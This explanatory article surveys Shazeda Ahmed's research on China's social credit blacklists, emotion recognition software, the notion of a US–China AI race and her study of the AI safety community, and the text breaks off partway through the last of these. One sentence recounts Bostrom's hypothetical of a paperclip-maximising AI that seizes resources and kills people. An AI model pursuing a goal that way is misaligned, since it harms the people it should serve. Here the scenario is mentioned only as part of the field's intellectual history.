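# Shazeda Ahmed's research on Chinese technology and the AI safety community

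## Ahmed's career and her account of China's social credit system

Shazeda Ahmed is a researcher in information studies who works on technology and politics in China and the United States. Her first major subject was China's social credit system, a set of government policies and databases meant to make people, companies and officials comply with laws and court orders. She has since co-written a report on the Chinese market for emotion recognition software and traced the history of the idea that the United States and China are in an AI race. In 2024, the journal First Monday published her study of the AI safety community, written with four co-authors.

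Ahmed earned her doctorate at the School of Information of the University of California, Berkeley. Her Social Science Research Council profile, *Shazeda Ahmed*, lists research posts at the Citizen Lab (a University of Toronto group that investigates digital security), the Mercator Institute for China Studies (a think tank in Berlin) and the AI Now Institute. It also lists a Fulbright fellowship at Peking University Law School and fellowships at two Stanford research centres. After a postdoctoral fellowship at Princeton, she moved to the University of California, Los Angeles. She is now a postdoctoral scholar in DataX, the university's data programme, according to UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*.

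Her methods are qualitative. Her early work draws on Chinese news media, trade journals, web forums and posts on the social network Weibo, and her fieldwork in Beijing added interviews. In all of this work, she asks who ends up deciding what gets built when a state wants a technology and companies have the skills to build it.

### How the court blacklist works

Ahmed's account centres on a list that Chinese courts publish of "judgment defaulters", people whom a court finds able but unwilling to carry out its order. She described the process in an interview for Stanford HAI's *HAI Fellow Shazeda Ahmed* (2020).

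A supplier sues Wei, a shopkeeper, over an unpaid bill of 60,000 yuan. Wei doesn't appear in court, and the judge orders him to pay. He has the money but lets the deadline pass. The court can now add him to its list, which The Wire China (2023) described as the most powerful of China's blacklists.

The listing is public. Ohlberg, Ahmed and Lang (2017) found in the MERICS report *Central Planning, Local Experiments* that authorities publish the names, photographs and state ID numbers of blacklisted people, and sometimes their home addresses. Anyone can search for Wei on the government website Credit China. The court also passes the list on. In *China's 'Social Credit System' Isn't What It Sometimes Seems*, the Leiden scholar Creemers (2018) counted more than 40 government departments and organisations that help enforce it, along with private companies. So when Wei tries to buy a high-speed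 rail ticket in an app, the app rejects the purchase and displays the reason. He also cannot fly or send his daughter to a private school, because Chinese law treats all three as "luxury consumption".

Ahmed told Stanford HAI that the companies act on the blacklists but do not draw them up. Some also help shame the people listed. One city's intermediate court worked with Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, to show users the faces of people on its blacklist and offer rewards for information about them. In two counties, one in Zhejiang and one in Henan, courts gave telephone companies the names of defaulters, some of whom owed only a few thousand yuan. Anyone who called a defaulter heard a message saying that the person was on a blacklist and asking the caller to persuade them to obey the court. The British innovation foundation Nesta also noted that names were displayed in cinemas.

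This pressure is meant to make Wei pay. Once he does, the court takes him off the list, as RADII's *Into the Black Mirror* explains. The advertisement showing his face may be harder to withdraw. Ahmed reported in 2020 that a small discussion had begun in China about courts that publicise debtors who have already paid. Chinese professors had also complained to her that the government had done no cost-benefit analysis, including of the harm to someone listed by mistake.

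### Four things that get confused

Much English-language coverage has run the court list together with three other things, one of which does not exist.

The court list is one of many blacklists. Creemers counted over a dozen at the central level in 2018, and government agencies keep lists for violations such as tax evasion, unpaid wages and customs offences. None of them involves a score; a person or company is either on the list or not. The legal scholar Jeremy Daum writes in *Untrustworthy* that the bans on plane tickets and other expensive purchases are essentially unique to the courts' list. Other agencies' lists lead to more routine penalties, such as limits on public funding, government contracts and professional licences, though these can affect unrelated fields. For example, a firm that the food regulator has blacklisted for selling tainted products may have trouble getting permission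 to trade securities.

Some cities do score their residents. Rongcheng, in Shandong province, gave each person up to 1,000 points and a grade from AAA to D, with deductions for offences such as running a traffic light. Shanghai offered a voluntary app that used government records to rate users "very good", "good" or "bad", with no punishment for a bad rating. SCCEI's *Assessing China's "National Model" Social Credit System*, a brief from a Stanford centre on the Chinese economy, puts the number of cities with such schemes at 19 out of about 330. Fan Liang, of Duke Kunshan University, counted 41 cities with systems at varying stages and another 38 running pilots. The counts probably differ because of different definitions of a system, but on either count most Chinese cities had none in operation.

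Sesame Credit is a commercial product from Ant Financial, a company spun off from the e-commerce group Alibaba. It gives users who opt in a score between 350 and 950, and a high score brings benefits such as renting a car without a deposit. Creemers likens it to a loyalty scheme and notes that a low score leads to no sanctions. In 2015 China's central bank let eight companies, including Ant, prepare pilots of this kind, but it later refused to license any of them. According to Ohlberg and colleagues, it refused because of poor privacy protection, the collection of data irrelevant to credit, and conflicts of interest. CHRGJ (2021), the human rights centre at New York University's law school, lists confusing Sesame with the government programme among the common errors in Western discussion. The confusion is understandable because Alibaba's payment app also enforces the court blacklist, but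 in that case the court sends the company a list of names.

China has no single national score for each citizen's morality. Drinhausen and Brussee (2021) add in *China's Social Credit System in 2021* that an all-encompassing score was never part of the original plan, and Daum found no mention of one in the 2014 planning document that launched the system or in any other high-level legal authority.

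### How her account changed

Ahmed's first account of social credit contained some of the confusions she now corrects in her work. In January 2017 she wrote two pieces for the Citizen Lab, one on the security of mobile payments and one on a possible social credit system. The next month she gave an interview, mostly about Sesame Credit, for China Digital Times' *China's Social Credit System* (2017). She said that individuals and businesses "get social credit scores", and repeated company statements that hours of video games lowered a Sesame score while buying diapers raised it. (Sesame later denied that purchases had any influence, as Creemers reported.) The court list came up only in passing, as an example of a punishment. But she also complained of comparisons with *1984* and pointed out that an episode of *Black Mirror*, which journalists often cited, assumed a system in which everyone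 already had a score. She suspected that the neglected story was a plainer one about getting Chinese people to spend more.

By December the emphasis had shifted to blacklists, which Ahmed and her co-authors put at the core of the national system in their MERICS report. They treated city scores and Sesame as pilots. For the report, they searched 48,152 Chinese news articles and 1,723 social media posts from the first half of 2017, and read policy documents and government websites. They found very little public debate. Neither state nor private media questioned whether the system should exist, and what criticism there was mostly targeted the companies. They acknowledged that censorship may explain part of this.

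The report's tone is much more alarmed than that of her later work. The authors write in the last chapter that the system "will fundamentally reshape China", and they expected successful pilots to spread nationwide. Judging by the following years, they overestimated the scoring pilots but were right about the blacklists, which continued to multiply.

"The Messy Truth About Social Credit", an essay from the magazine Logic that ChinaFile republished in April 2019, opens with Ahmed's complaint that nearly every article her news alerts bring her contains several factual errors. An undated explainer, *China's social credit system*, also attributes to her the argument that the Chinese state has tracked its citizens' behaviour for decades and that social credit extends the blacklists of the past. The internet makes these blacklists harder to evade. Two generations ago, a debtor might have moved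 to a town where nobody knew about the debt, but now the app he needs to buy a ticket has a record of it.

Her dissertation, *State-Firm Co-production of China's Social Credit System*, argues that technology companies helped shape the system rather than simply building what the central government designed. Beijing set vague goals and gave little guidance, and firms took advantage of this. Ahmed studied three large companies, in financial technology, ride-hailing and food delivery, and identified at least four ways they negotiated over their data. They resisted orders from government bodies that they thought lacked the authority to issue them. They built internal ratings of their users to comply with laws that had not yet passed. They handed over totals instead of individual records, for instance on ride-hailing passengers' unpaid debts. They also set up narrow data-sharing channels for a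 single purpose, such as monitoring food safety incidents.

Hundreds of smaller firms won government contracts to build provincial and city databases and scoring platforms, then trained the officials who would use them and explained the policy documents to the public.

The city officials she interviewed were cautious too. She told UCLA DataX that they feared exceeding their powers if they "double-punished" people already on a blacklist, and that they were wary of company data they couldn't check. The companies wanted to design their own solutions before the state could impose any. Officials and employees have reasons to present themselves as restrained when talking to a foreign researcher, so their accounts need some care. The data-sharing arrangements are stronger evidence because they show what companies did.

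Ahmed's account is probably compatible with the 2021 MERICS report's finding that the private technology sector "continues to be excluded" from developing the official system, though the two seem to conflict. A contractor can build a city's database without helping ministries write the rules, and Sesame's failure to get a licence is consistent with both accounts. Still, "co-production" is a strong word for the work of many of the small firms, which delivered software under procurement contracts.

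### Does it work?

When asked this in 2020, Ahmed said she did not know. She had only recently received ethical approval to interview people on blacklists, and the pandemic kept her out of China. She had seen news stories about people who felt ostracised, especially in thinly populated areas, but had not been able to talk to them. She also had not worked out exactly how the courts send their lists to companies.

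In her dissertation, Ahmed concludes that the system was ineffective at its stated goal of strengthening social trust. She borrows the political scientist Iza Ding's term "performative governance" for a state that makes a show of responding to the public's demands without meeting them. She argues that by defining distrust as a lack of information, the government invited technological fixes and may have drawn attention away from how the state and the industry had themselves damaged trust.

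This leaves part of the 2020 question open. Wei may pay his supplier because he wants to take the train, and his neighbours may trust one another no more than before. Interviews with firms and officials cannot establish whether blacklists make more defaulters pay, which would require court statistics and comparisons between places. Others share Ahmed's wider view. *Governing Everything*, a dissertation from the University of California, San Diego, found that scoring did not make society more legible to the state. The China Story's *Is China's Social Credit System As We Know It Dead?* attributes the system's problems to vague ambitions, thin funding and institutional in-fighting, all common in government IT projects.

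### How dangerous is it?

Creemers and Daum agree with Ahmed on nearly all the facts. Creemers found no artificial intelligence or algorithmic decision-making in the blacklists, and judged the system not primarily political, since the Chinese government has much more targeted tools against separatism and subversion. Daum worries that exaggerating the system distracts from graver abuses in Xinjiang and makes surveillance elsewhere look acceptable by comparison. Their agreement is slightly weaker evidence than three independent findings would be, because Creemers thanks both Ahmed and Daum for their help.

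Other legal scholars accept the same facts but are far more worried. In *Rule of Trust* (2018), Chen, Lin and Liu also reject the story of a universal score, but they object to the blacklists. They argue that "trust" is a vague and growing category, so people cannot tell in advance what the state will punish, and that the penalties fall hardest on people who are already disadvantaged. They add that joint punishment by many agencies imposes sanctions beyond those the law prescribes for the original offence. Creemers similarly describes joint punishment as deliberately disproportionate, and Ahmed's city officials feared the same thing when they talked about double punishment. Cheung and Chen, in *From Datafication to Data State*, go further and see a model of government in which the state can monitor, evaluate and control its subjects through data, leaving them little room to defend their autonomy.

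Some of the forecasts on this side now look wrong. *Constructing a Data-Driven Society* described a system on track to be fully deployed on 1.4 billion citizens by 2020, with rewards and punishments based on scores. Chen and colleagues warned of a version that would use facial recognition and predictive policing, but in 2021 MERICS still rated social credit the least digitised of China's technology-driven monitoring schemes.

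The best evidence for the worried side comes from a single city of one million people, which Chuncheng Liu and Akos Rona-Tas call Meritown. The government presents its scoring scheme as a national model. Liu and Rona-Tas analysed the city's 2019 rulebook and 45 other policy documents, and conducted more than 100 interviews between 2019 and 2022. According to SCCEI's summary of the study, every adult starts with 1,000 points, and 389 rules add or subtract points, of which 124 are rewards and 265 are punishments. Top scorers get discounts on their heating bills, while people with a D face police monitoring.

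About two thirds of the punishable acts were already offences under existing law, which partly supports Daum's earlier claim that deductions in local schemes result from violations of legal obligations. Political behaviour makes up a quarter of the 71 most severe offences, more than any other category, and 67 per cent of the political offences involve petitioning the local government, which Chinese law allows. Creemers's description, "not primarily political", holds for the national blacklists but looks too generous here. The scoring is also strange, because 300 hours of volunteering can cancel out the penalty for abusing a family member. Rural residents face 28 per cent of the penalties, compared with 12 per cent for urban residents, but get 6 per cent of the reward opportunities, compared with 48 per cent.

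In 2020, Ahmed described city schemes as rudimentary programmes that mostly offered small rewards and that most residents had never heard of. That may well be true of the typical scheme, but Meritown shows how much further a determined local government could take the same idea. Ahmed also saw potential for harm, and told Stanford HAI that part of her dissertation was about where the system "maybe goes too far and what rights it might harm". She differs from Chen and colleagues mostly in emphasis, because she starts from what officials and companies do with the rules, while they start from what the rules permit. The rules matter more for someone in Wei's position, who has little protection if an official decides to use them in full.

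### The rules of 2025 and 2026

The Chinese government has continued to develop the system since Ahmed's fieldwork. On 31 March 2025, the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued a guideline with 23 measures for a system meant to cover all types of entities under unified rules. Much of it concerns business. According to Interesse's *China's Social Credit System Raises Stakes for Dishonest Businesses*, companies that officials class as seriously dishonest lose access to government funds, tax incentives and securities offerings, and new industry blacklists are to cover fields such as property, internet services and energy. A national social credit law, which would give the system a firmer legal basis, had not been enacted as of January 2026, according to NPC Observer's *Social Credit System Development Law*.

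The most detailed new rules come from the financial regulator and took effect on 1 October 2026. The reporter 倪 (2026) describes them in *严重失信主体名单管理制度出台 金融信用监管闭环加快形成*, an article in China's Economic Information Daily. The regulator may blacklist anyone who obtains loans by fraud or gets a licence through deception or bribery, as well as institutions that have lost their licence as a punishment. It must first give notice and hear the party's defence. After a year on the list, a party that meets three conditions can apply for early removal.

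These provisions make one part of Ahmed's account out of date. In 2017 she and her co-authors found no uniform standards for "credit repair", the process for regaining good standing after being listed, and some provinces were suggesting volunteer work or gifts to charity. Finance, at least, now has a national procedure, and a hearing before the listing should catch some of the mistakes that worried her in 2020. Credit repair is slower under this procedure than under the courts' version, since Wei can leave the defaulter list by paying his debt while a loan fraudster must wait at least a year. The penalties have not softened. 倪 quotes one economist who praises the rules for ensuring that a party who breaks trust in one place faces restrictions everywhere, and another who expects them to constrain people who work in finance for life.

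The expansion does not refute her conclusion that the system failed to build trust, because governments often extend programmes that do not work. Her findings about companies are the most likely to be out of date. The bargaining she recorded depended on firms' freedom to write their own rules, which, as she told UCLA DataX, has since narrowed.

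## Emotion recognition in China and the idea of a US–China AI race

Ahmed began studying emotion recognition, software said to infer feelings from faces, voices, posture or gait, while she was still working on her dissertation. She and the lawyer Vidushi Marda wrote *Emotional Entanglement* (2021) for ARTICLE 19, a British organisation that campaigns for free expression. They called for a worldwide ban on the technology.

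Ahmed and Marda worked mostly from Chinese-language documents. They searched two academic databases and the Chinese news. In a business directory, they found 19 companies tagged as working on emotion recognition, eight of which sold products in the three sectors they had chosen (education, public security and driving). Articles about those eight led them to 19 more, making 27 in total. They kept only companies with credible sources and named customers, so the list does not cover the whole market, and they could not tell whether a few of the companies were still operating. Much of their evidence is marketing material and local news, which is better evidence of what the companies promised, and to whom, than of how well the products worked.

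### From camera to decision

In May 2018, Hangzhou No. 11 Middle School unveiled a system it had developed with Hikvision, the world's biggest maker of surveillance cameras. Three cameras at the front of the classroom scanned the students' faces every 30 seconds. The software gave each face one of seven labels, such as "happiness", "fear" or "neutral", and sorted behaviour into six types, such as reading, writing or resting one's head on the desk. It then gave each student an A, B or C. According to the school, only resting one's head on the desk counted as negative, and students who did it often enough got a C. Twenty minutes into the lesson, the teacher's screen showed a list of inattentive students for three minutes.

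Teachers decided how to respond. One told reporters that they sometimes glanced at the screen but had never criticised a student for appearing on it. Students took the system more seriously, at least at first. One no longer dared to be absent-minded in class, while others noticed attentive classmates getting a C and concluded that the system was inaccurate. The vice-principal accepted that it might mark sick students as inattentive and suggested that the school nurse keep a "white list" of them. By spring 2019 the school had stopped analysing facial expressions, though the cameras still detected when students put their heads on their desks.

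The police product comes from CM Cross, a Shenzhen company. Its software estimates a suspect's heart rate, blood pressure and other physiological signs from camera images and converts them into a "tension index", with results such as "normal", "moderate attention" and "additional inspection suggested". The officer then decides whether to press the suspect further.

A 2014 paper from the People's Public Security University of China describes how an officer might use such signals in an interrogation. The officer mentions names and objects connected with the crime, watches for "micro-expressions" (very brief facial movements), and treats any word that provokes one as a clue. Someone who isn't being questioned could therefore become a suspect because the person being questioned reacted to their name.

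Companies that use emotion recognition in cars tend to treat tiredness as an emotion. The insurer Ping An, for example, demonstrated a system that predicts accidents from drivers' facial expressions and signs of fatigue. A reporter who tested a Great Wall Motors car found that it played more up-tempo music when its system classified the reporter as angry.

### Does a face show a feeling?

Ahmed and Marda trace these products to the psychologist Paul Ekman, who argued in the 1960s that people everywhere show the same basic emotions with the same facial expressions. He and a colleague added that micro-expressions reveal feelings people try to hide. Most of the evidence Ahmed and Marda cite goes against his theory. A panel led by Lisa Feldman Barrett reviewed about 1,000 papers and concluded that scientists know too little about how faces express emotion to support important real-world uses.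 Axios' *China touts dubious emotion recognition tech* (2019) contrasted the same review with the claims vendors were making at a Chinese police expo. Lauren Rhue ran photographs of professional basketball players through two commercial systems. She found that the Chinese one rated Black faces as twice as angry as white ones, and Microsoft's rated them as three times as angry.

Vendors reply that they measure more than faces. In *China leads in emotion recognition tech, reinforces privacy rules to tackle abuse* (2021), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, CM Cross's chief executive said his company's software captures signs people cannot control, such as muscle tremors and heart rate. The head of EmoKit, another vendor, put the accuracy of such products at 70 to 95 per cent.

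A racing heart is harder to fake than a smile, but it does not show what caused it. Innocent people get nervous too when police question them. The accuracy figures also depend on what the companies count as a correct answer. A startup called Miaodong said the accuracy of its interrogation software rose from 50 to 80 per cent after a police bureau shared old interrogation videos. Another company, Xinktech, had police officers help label more than 2,000 hours of footage. Software trained on such labels may only learn to reproduce the officers' judgements.

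Even software that is 95 per cent accurate flags mostly innocent people when very few of those screened are guilty. Global Times describes a highway checkpoint where software picks out nervous passengers and officers then find drugs. Suppose 10,000 people pass through, ten of them carrying drugs, and the software correctly classifies 95 per cent of each group. It flags nine or ten smugglers and about 500 innocent people, so roughly 98 per cent of those flagged are not carrying drugs. At 70 per cent accuracy, it flags seven smugglers and about 3,000 innocent people.

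The scientific objection is therefore strong against software that names emotions or picks out suspects, but much weaker against a camera that detects a driver's eyes closing, which does not need to infer a feeling. The objection alone also cannot justify a permanent ban, since someone might eventually build a system that works. Ahmed and Marda reject the idea that the technology will improve with time, but they also make an argument that would apply even if it did.

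### If it worked

If CM Cross's platform were always right, the police would get an answer even from a suspect who stayed silent. Ahmed and Marda argue that this defeats the right not to testify against oneself in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which China signed in 1998 but had not ratified when they wrote. EmoKit's own marketing supports their argument. It described stricter rules on evidence and suspects' rights as a "pain point" that meant police needed new technology to solve cases.

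This argument has a gap, because courts in many countries let police take fingerprints and blood from unwilling suspects, and a judge might treat heart rate data the same way. The argument from freedom of expression is harder to answer. Two researchers at Sichuan Police College proposed a border inspection system that would use micro-expressions to find supporters of Tibetan independence, and greater accuracy would make that system more harmful. Uguz (2025) argues more generally in *How AI-Powered Emotional Surveillance Can Threaten Personal Autonomy and Democracy* that people who know a machine can read their feelings will start to hide or fake them, and some of the Chinese students had already learned to stare straight ahead.

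Vendors defend the technology by saying it could save lives. CM Cross's chief executive cited a bus driver in Guizhou who drove into a reservoir in 2020, killing 21 people. According to the Taipei Times (2021), Chen, speaking for the vendor Taigusys, said that technology could have prevented a stabbing of 41 people in Guangxi, also in 2020. Both claims are hypothetical, and the Guizhou driver crashed on purpose, so the software would have had to detect an intention. Another expert quoted by Global Times regretted that an American jail had not assessed a prisoner and kept him longer, since he later killed four police officers. Keeping him longer would have meant holding him for a crime he had not yet committed.

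Global Times called the ARTICLE 19 report "slander", partly because many other countries use the technology. Ahmed and Marda had covered some of those countries. They found Chinese vendors and police researchers citing an American airport screening programme as a success without mentioning that US government auditors had criticised its scientific basis.

Human rights law allows intrusions on privacy that have a legal basis and a legitimate aim, and are necessary and proportionate. A camera that only woke a drowsy bus driver might pass that test. The case for a ban is convincing in classrooms, prisons and interrogation rooms, because people there cannot refuse. But the ban Ahmed and Marda want also covers the design, development and export of emotion recognition for any purpose. Their evidence does not support a ban that broad, and they did not examine medical uses in depth.

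### The rules since

The European Union has adopted a much narrower ban. As Uguz explains, its AI Act prohibits emotion inference only at work and in education, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. Other uses are legal if they meet the requirements for high-risk systems. The Hangzhou classroom system as first installed would be illegal in a European school, but a European police force could in principle buy a platform like CM Cross's.

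China has no equivalent ban. Its 2025 measures on facial recognition cover using faces to identify people, not to infer what they feel. In April 2026, five Chinese agencies issued rules that the University of Cologne's *Love, Simulated* describes as covering services that simulate a human personality and offer sustained emotional interaction. That includes companion chatbots but probably not a camera in an interrogation room.

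General privacy law offers limited protection. The national standard that Ahmed and Marda examined waived the consent requirement for public safety and criminal investigations, the grounds police would use. Nesta similarly found that Chinese privacy law protects people's data from companies but does not limit the government's access to it.

### Chinese debate about AI ethics

Ahmed found that Chinese research on emotion recognition rarely discussed privacy or civil rights. The papers she and Marda read on classroom uses did not consider harms to students, and police researchers worried mostly about poor lighting or suspects who faked their emotions. She told the Guardian, in remarks reprinted in AI Now Institute's *Smile for the camera*, that China lacked the kind of critical discussion of racism and ethnicity that Americans were having.

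Her finding about privacy holds for that technical literature but not for China as a whole. Ahmed's own work describes a spirited argument about privacy in China, set off by the Hangzhou cameras. *Online public discourse on artificial intelligence and ethics in China* (Mao and Shi-Kupfer, 2021) found lively discussion on two social media platforms among scholars, industry figures, journalists and the public. *AI ethics with Chinese characteristics?* (Zhu, 2022) reviewed work by Chinese academics and found that they tended to prefer binding regulation to ethical guidelines. The debate has limits, though. *Affective counterpublics under constraint* (Zhang, 2025) analysed 20,037 posts on Weibo and found that institutions promoted compliance while ordinary users turned to satire.

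Her point about race has held up better. In 2019 a Chinese industry alliance pledged to test algorithms for racial discrimination. Yet Taigusys's emotion software sorted people into "yellow", "white", "black" and "Arabs", and the company did not explain why. Wakefield reported for the BBC that a Chinese software company had tested its product on Uyghurs (*AI emotion-detection software tested on Uyghurs*). MERICS's *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives* describes genuine concern for AI ethics in China alongside state use of AI for ethnic profiling. Much of the silence about race is probably because discussing it in this context means discussing Xinjiang.

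Ahmed also wrote a 2020 workshop paper with the law professor Dai Xin on China's "smart courts", which use software to transcribe trials, manage cases and compare a case with earlier ones. The abstract in Stanford Ethics in Society's *HAI Weekly Seminar with Shazeda Ahmed* says that supporters promise efficiency, fair outcomes and transparency, and that the Chinese literature lacks consensus. The paper does not seem to have appeared in a journal, so its findings remain preliminary. Officials have since become more careful. According to Caixin Global's *China's Top Court Draws Red Line on AI in Courtrooms* (2026), China's top judge told the national legislature in March that AI must keep to an "assistive" role.

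### "Technological jingoism"

American officials and executives often treat Chinese technology as the product of a single state with a single plan. Ahmed calls this attitude "technological jingoism", a phrase that appears in *China in Global Tech Discourse*, a 2021 essay by Whittaker, Ahmed and Kak. On Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, she later defined it as "over-securitization", or treating social and economic questions about technology as threats to national security. Her main example was the American campaign to ban TikTok.

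The idea of an AI race is part of this, and Ahmed thinks it has a precedent. She told UCLA DataX that in the 1980s Japan planned a large AI programme to support a shrinking workforce and care for its elderly. People at Stanford and in the US military presented it as a bid for world domination through military AI, which helped the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, raise money for its own AI work. A slump in AI funding soon followed. The comparison shows how useful a foreign rival can be to people seeking funds, but it is less informative about China, because Japan was an American ally and China is a military competitor.

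Ahmed also asks people in China whether they feel they are in an arms race with the United States. They often say no, and talk about graduates who cannot find jobs or about how to regulate AI. These are informal conversations, and the people she meets may know little about military planning. Official documents give her firmer support. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* points out that China's AI+ Initiative, its main national AI strategy, never mentions artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence. The initiative focuses on spreading AI through the economy. But in 2017 China's government declared that it wanted to be a world leader in AI by 2030, and the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they are pursuing AGI.

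Whittaker and colleagues argue that companies use the race to justify their own growth and resist regulation. Transformer gives examples. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting facial recognition could leave America behind China. The same warning appeared in 2024 on a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which opposed a California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful AI models. In 2017 Sam Altman reportedly told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

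People can use the idea of a US–China AI race to justify opposite policies. The Biden administration restricted chip sales to stop China reaching AGI first, while Trump's adviser David Sacks argued that America would win if Chinese AI ran on American chips. The idea is therefore of very little use for deciding policy. Companies profit from it, but it could still be true.

### Competition and the finish line

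People who take the rivalry seriously have good evidence. R Street Institute's *America Can Still Lose the AI Race* warns that China is increasingly outperforming the United States and its allies, and could export an authoritarian model of technology. Chinese companies can build competitive models. Povolny's *Discourse About the AI Race is Devolving into Clash of Civilizations Nonsense* (2025) recounts that when DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, Americans in the industry began to argue about whether their country would keep its lead. Sacks said that R1 showed the race was very competitive, and that Trump had been right to revoke Biden's executive order on AI.

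American companies have more money and computing power than their Chinese rivals. Transformer reports that US companies are putting hundreds of billions of dollars into data centres. Zhipu has raised around $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Chinese labs have fewer advanced chips, and Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution sees them competing instead on efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical products.

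The US government has added to the shortage through the controls it imposed in October 2022 on advanced chips and the equipment for making them. American companies disagree about the controls. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has called for them to be tightened, while the chipmaker Nvidia has called them "misguided". Even if people in Beijing don't talk about an arms race, Chinese companies are in a competition, and American policy can set them back.

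A race with a finish line also requires both sides to be heading for the same goal and whoever gets there first to keep the advantage. China's published plans give little sign that the two countries share a goal. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* takes the rivalry seriously too, but finds that none of the competitors has a clear vision of what "winning" would look like. The lasting advantage is an assumption. According to Transformer, the idea spread in Washington after the release of ChatGPT that AGI would arrive suddenly and give lasting dominance to whoever built it first.

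That could happen if AI speeds up AI research enough for a small lead to keep growing. This is a serious possibility, because the leading labs already give AI a growing share of their research, and nothing Ahmed heard in China rules it out. But it is a forecast about the technology, and evidence that two countries are competing cannot confirm it. Ahmed noticed that Americans who discussed an AI race increasingly meant a race to AGI. She told UCLA DataX that she began studying the AI safety community to find out why.

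## The study of how the AI safety community produces knowledge

Ahmed carried out this study at Princeton with four colleagues from the university's Center for Information Technology Policy: Klaudia Jaźwińska, Archana Ahlawat, Amy Winecoff and Mona Wang. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), they ask how the AI safety community is "developed and maintained through social, intellectual, and organizational practices". They use the term "AI safety community" for the network, rooted partly in effective altruism, that works to reduce catastrophic risks from advanced AI. Field-building is the deliberate effort to grow a research field by recruiting, training, funding and connecting people.

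The paper opens with an imagined undergraduate who studies computer science at an American research university and is interested in the ethics of what she is learning to build. She joins a student group that reads the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and finds web forums where people debate how AI will shape humanity's future. She decides to make a career of reducing AI's risks and takes a job building large language models at a technology company. In her spare time she reads papers on the forums about making such models safer. Then she realises that the same community increasingly shapes how industry, universities, the media and governments think about AI.

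Each step is ordinary, but the authors argue that the steps belong together. They call the network an "epistemic community", meaning one with shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge. A community's "epistemic culture" is the practices and institutions it uses to produce and accept claims, such as cross-examination in a court or experiments in a laboratory. The sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina popularized the term by comparing particle physicists with molecular biologists.

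### Starting from the FTX Future Fund

The team began by looking at the grants made by the FTX Future Fund, through which Sam Bankman-Fried, then a cryptocurrency billionaire, gave money to effective altruist and longtermist causes in 2022. Ahmed explained why in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, a Tech Policy Press podcast (Hendrix, 2024). As a graduate student at Berkeley, she had kept meeting a tightly clustered group with these interests at AI events. They weren't mainstream but were well placed to have influence, and she expected the new money to boost them.

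Grants also brought outsiders into the AI safety community. Some paid for computer science professors to spend a semester on research instead of teaching. According to Ahmed, the professors saw this as just a grant and did not look into the ideas behind the funding.

The fund lasted less than a year. After FTX collapsed in November 2022, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and the others who ran the fund announced that they no longer worked there and apologised to the people they had funded. Ahmed had asked her co-authors what their study would be worth if the whole community dissolved by 2023, though the community grew instead. They decided that the study would still show how AI hype cycles work and what beliefs people will build careers around.

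Starting with this fund probably influenced what the team found. An effective altruist funder tends to choose people who share its aims, so tracing its grants will often lead back to effective altruism. The grants are a good guide to one part of the field, but they cannot show what share of all AI safety work it represents. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider a much broader definition that covers any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI. They find this in tension with how AI safety researchers and organisations often talk about their field. The broad definition would include many researchers with no connection to Bankman-Fried's money or ideas.

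### How three ideas came together

The authors date the community to the early 2000s and trace three ideas that brought its members together: effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety. Ahmed summarised this history on the podcast Overthink. Philosophy graduate students from Oxford and Cambridge founded effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good. They drew on utilitarianism, which judges actions by how much they add to overall welfare. One proposal was "earning to give", which meant taking the best-paid job available and donating 10 per cent of the income, then gradually more. The hosts' example of a typical early recommendation was to pay for deworming medicine in Kenya before schools, because sick children cannot learn.

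Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. On this view, if a trillion people could live in the future provided humanity survives, reducing the chance of extinction by one in a million would be worth a million lives on average, which few health charities could match. This reasoning directs attention to existential risks, those that threaten human extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* traces the concept to that Oxford institute, which closed on 16 April 2024 after 19 years, two days after First Monday published Ahmed's study.

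Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) applied the concept to AI. In his best-known example, a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips takes every resource it can reach and kills people in the process, without malice. AI safety researchers hope to prevent such outcomes through alignment, which means making AI systems act on the values or intentions people want them to have. Someone who accepts the whole chain of reasoning has a strong reason to work on AI safety.

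A person can fear extinction without giving special weight to the distant future, because extinction would kill everyone now alive. Ahmed found that not all the people she interviewed identified as effective altruists or believed in longtermism. She had also met people who wore the movement's merchandise but said they just liked the community. The history explains where the field's central ideas came from better than it explains what any particular member believes.

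### Forums and career advice

The student passes through four "sites", the authors' term for the places where the community recruits people and produces knowledge. She begins with web forums, chiefly LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, where company researchers, students and volunteers post. Ahmed told Overthink that people put up research without peer review and quickly build on one another's work because they think the problem is urgent. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises the study as finding a close-knit network that has its own jargon and relies heavily on trust and reputation.

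Forum readers also expect a post to make its point quickly. When someone shared the First Monday paper on LessWrong, one commenter complained about its large blocks of text and said they had trouble finding the main takeaway.

The website 80,000 Hours gives career advice that draws readers into the field. It ranks problems by how important, tractable and neglected they are, and runs a job board sorted by cause. When Ahmed and her colleagues began their study, it presented AI safety as a neglected problem. Our student could have found her job there, since the board listed openings at OpenAI and Anthropic, and later at Microsoft and in the British government. People reach the other three sites through the forums and the job board, and they can also publish their work on the forums.

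Members of the community have described this connection themselves. *The case for building more and better epistemic institutions*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists the forum, the forecasting platform Metaculus, conferences and surveys as ways to create and organise knowledge. Its author, who approves of the connection, calls improving them "a neglected form of community-building". This is very close to the study's main thesis that community-building and knowledge production reinforce each other.

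### Forecasting

Metaculus users put probabilities on questions about the future, and the platform scores their forecasts once the answers are known. The best forecasters are well calibrated, so events they call 70 per cent likely happen about 70 per cent of the time. The student could build a reputation there without a doctorate or a famous employer, which makes Metaculus more open than most academic fields.

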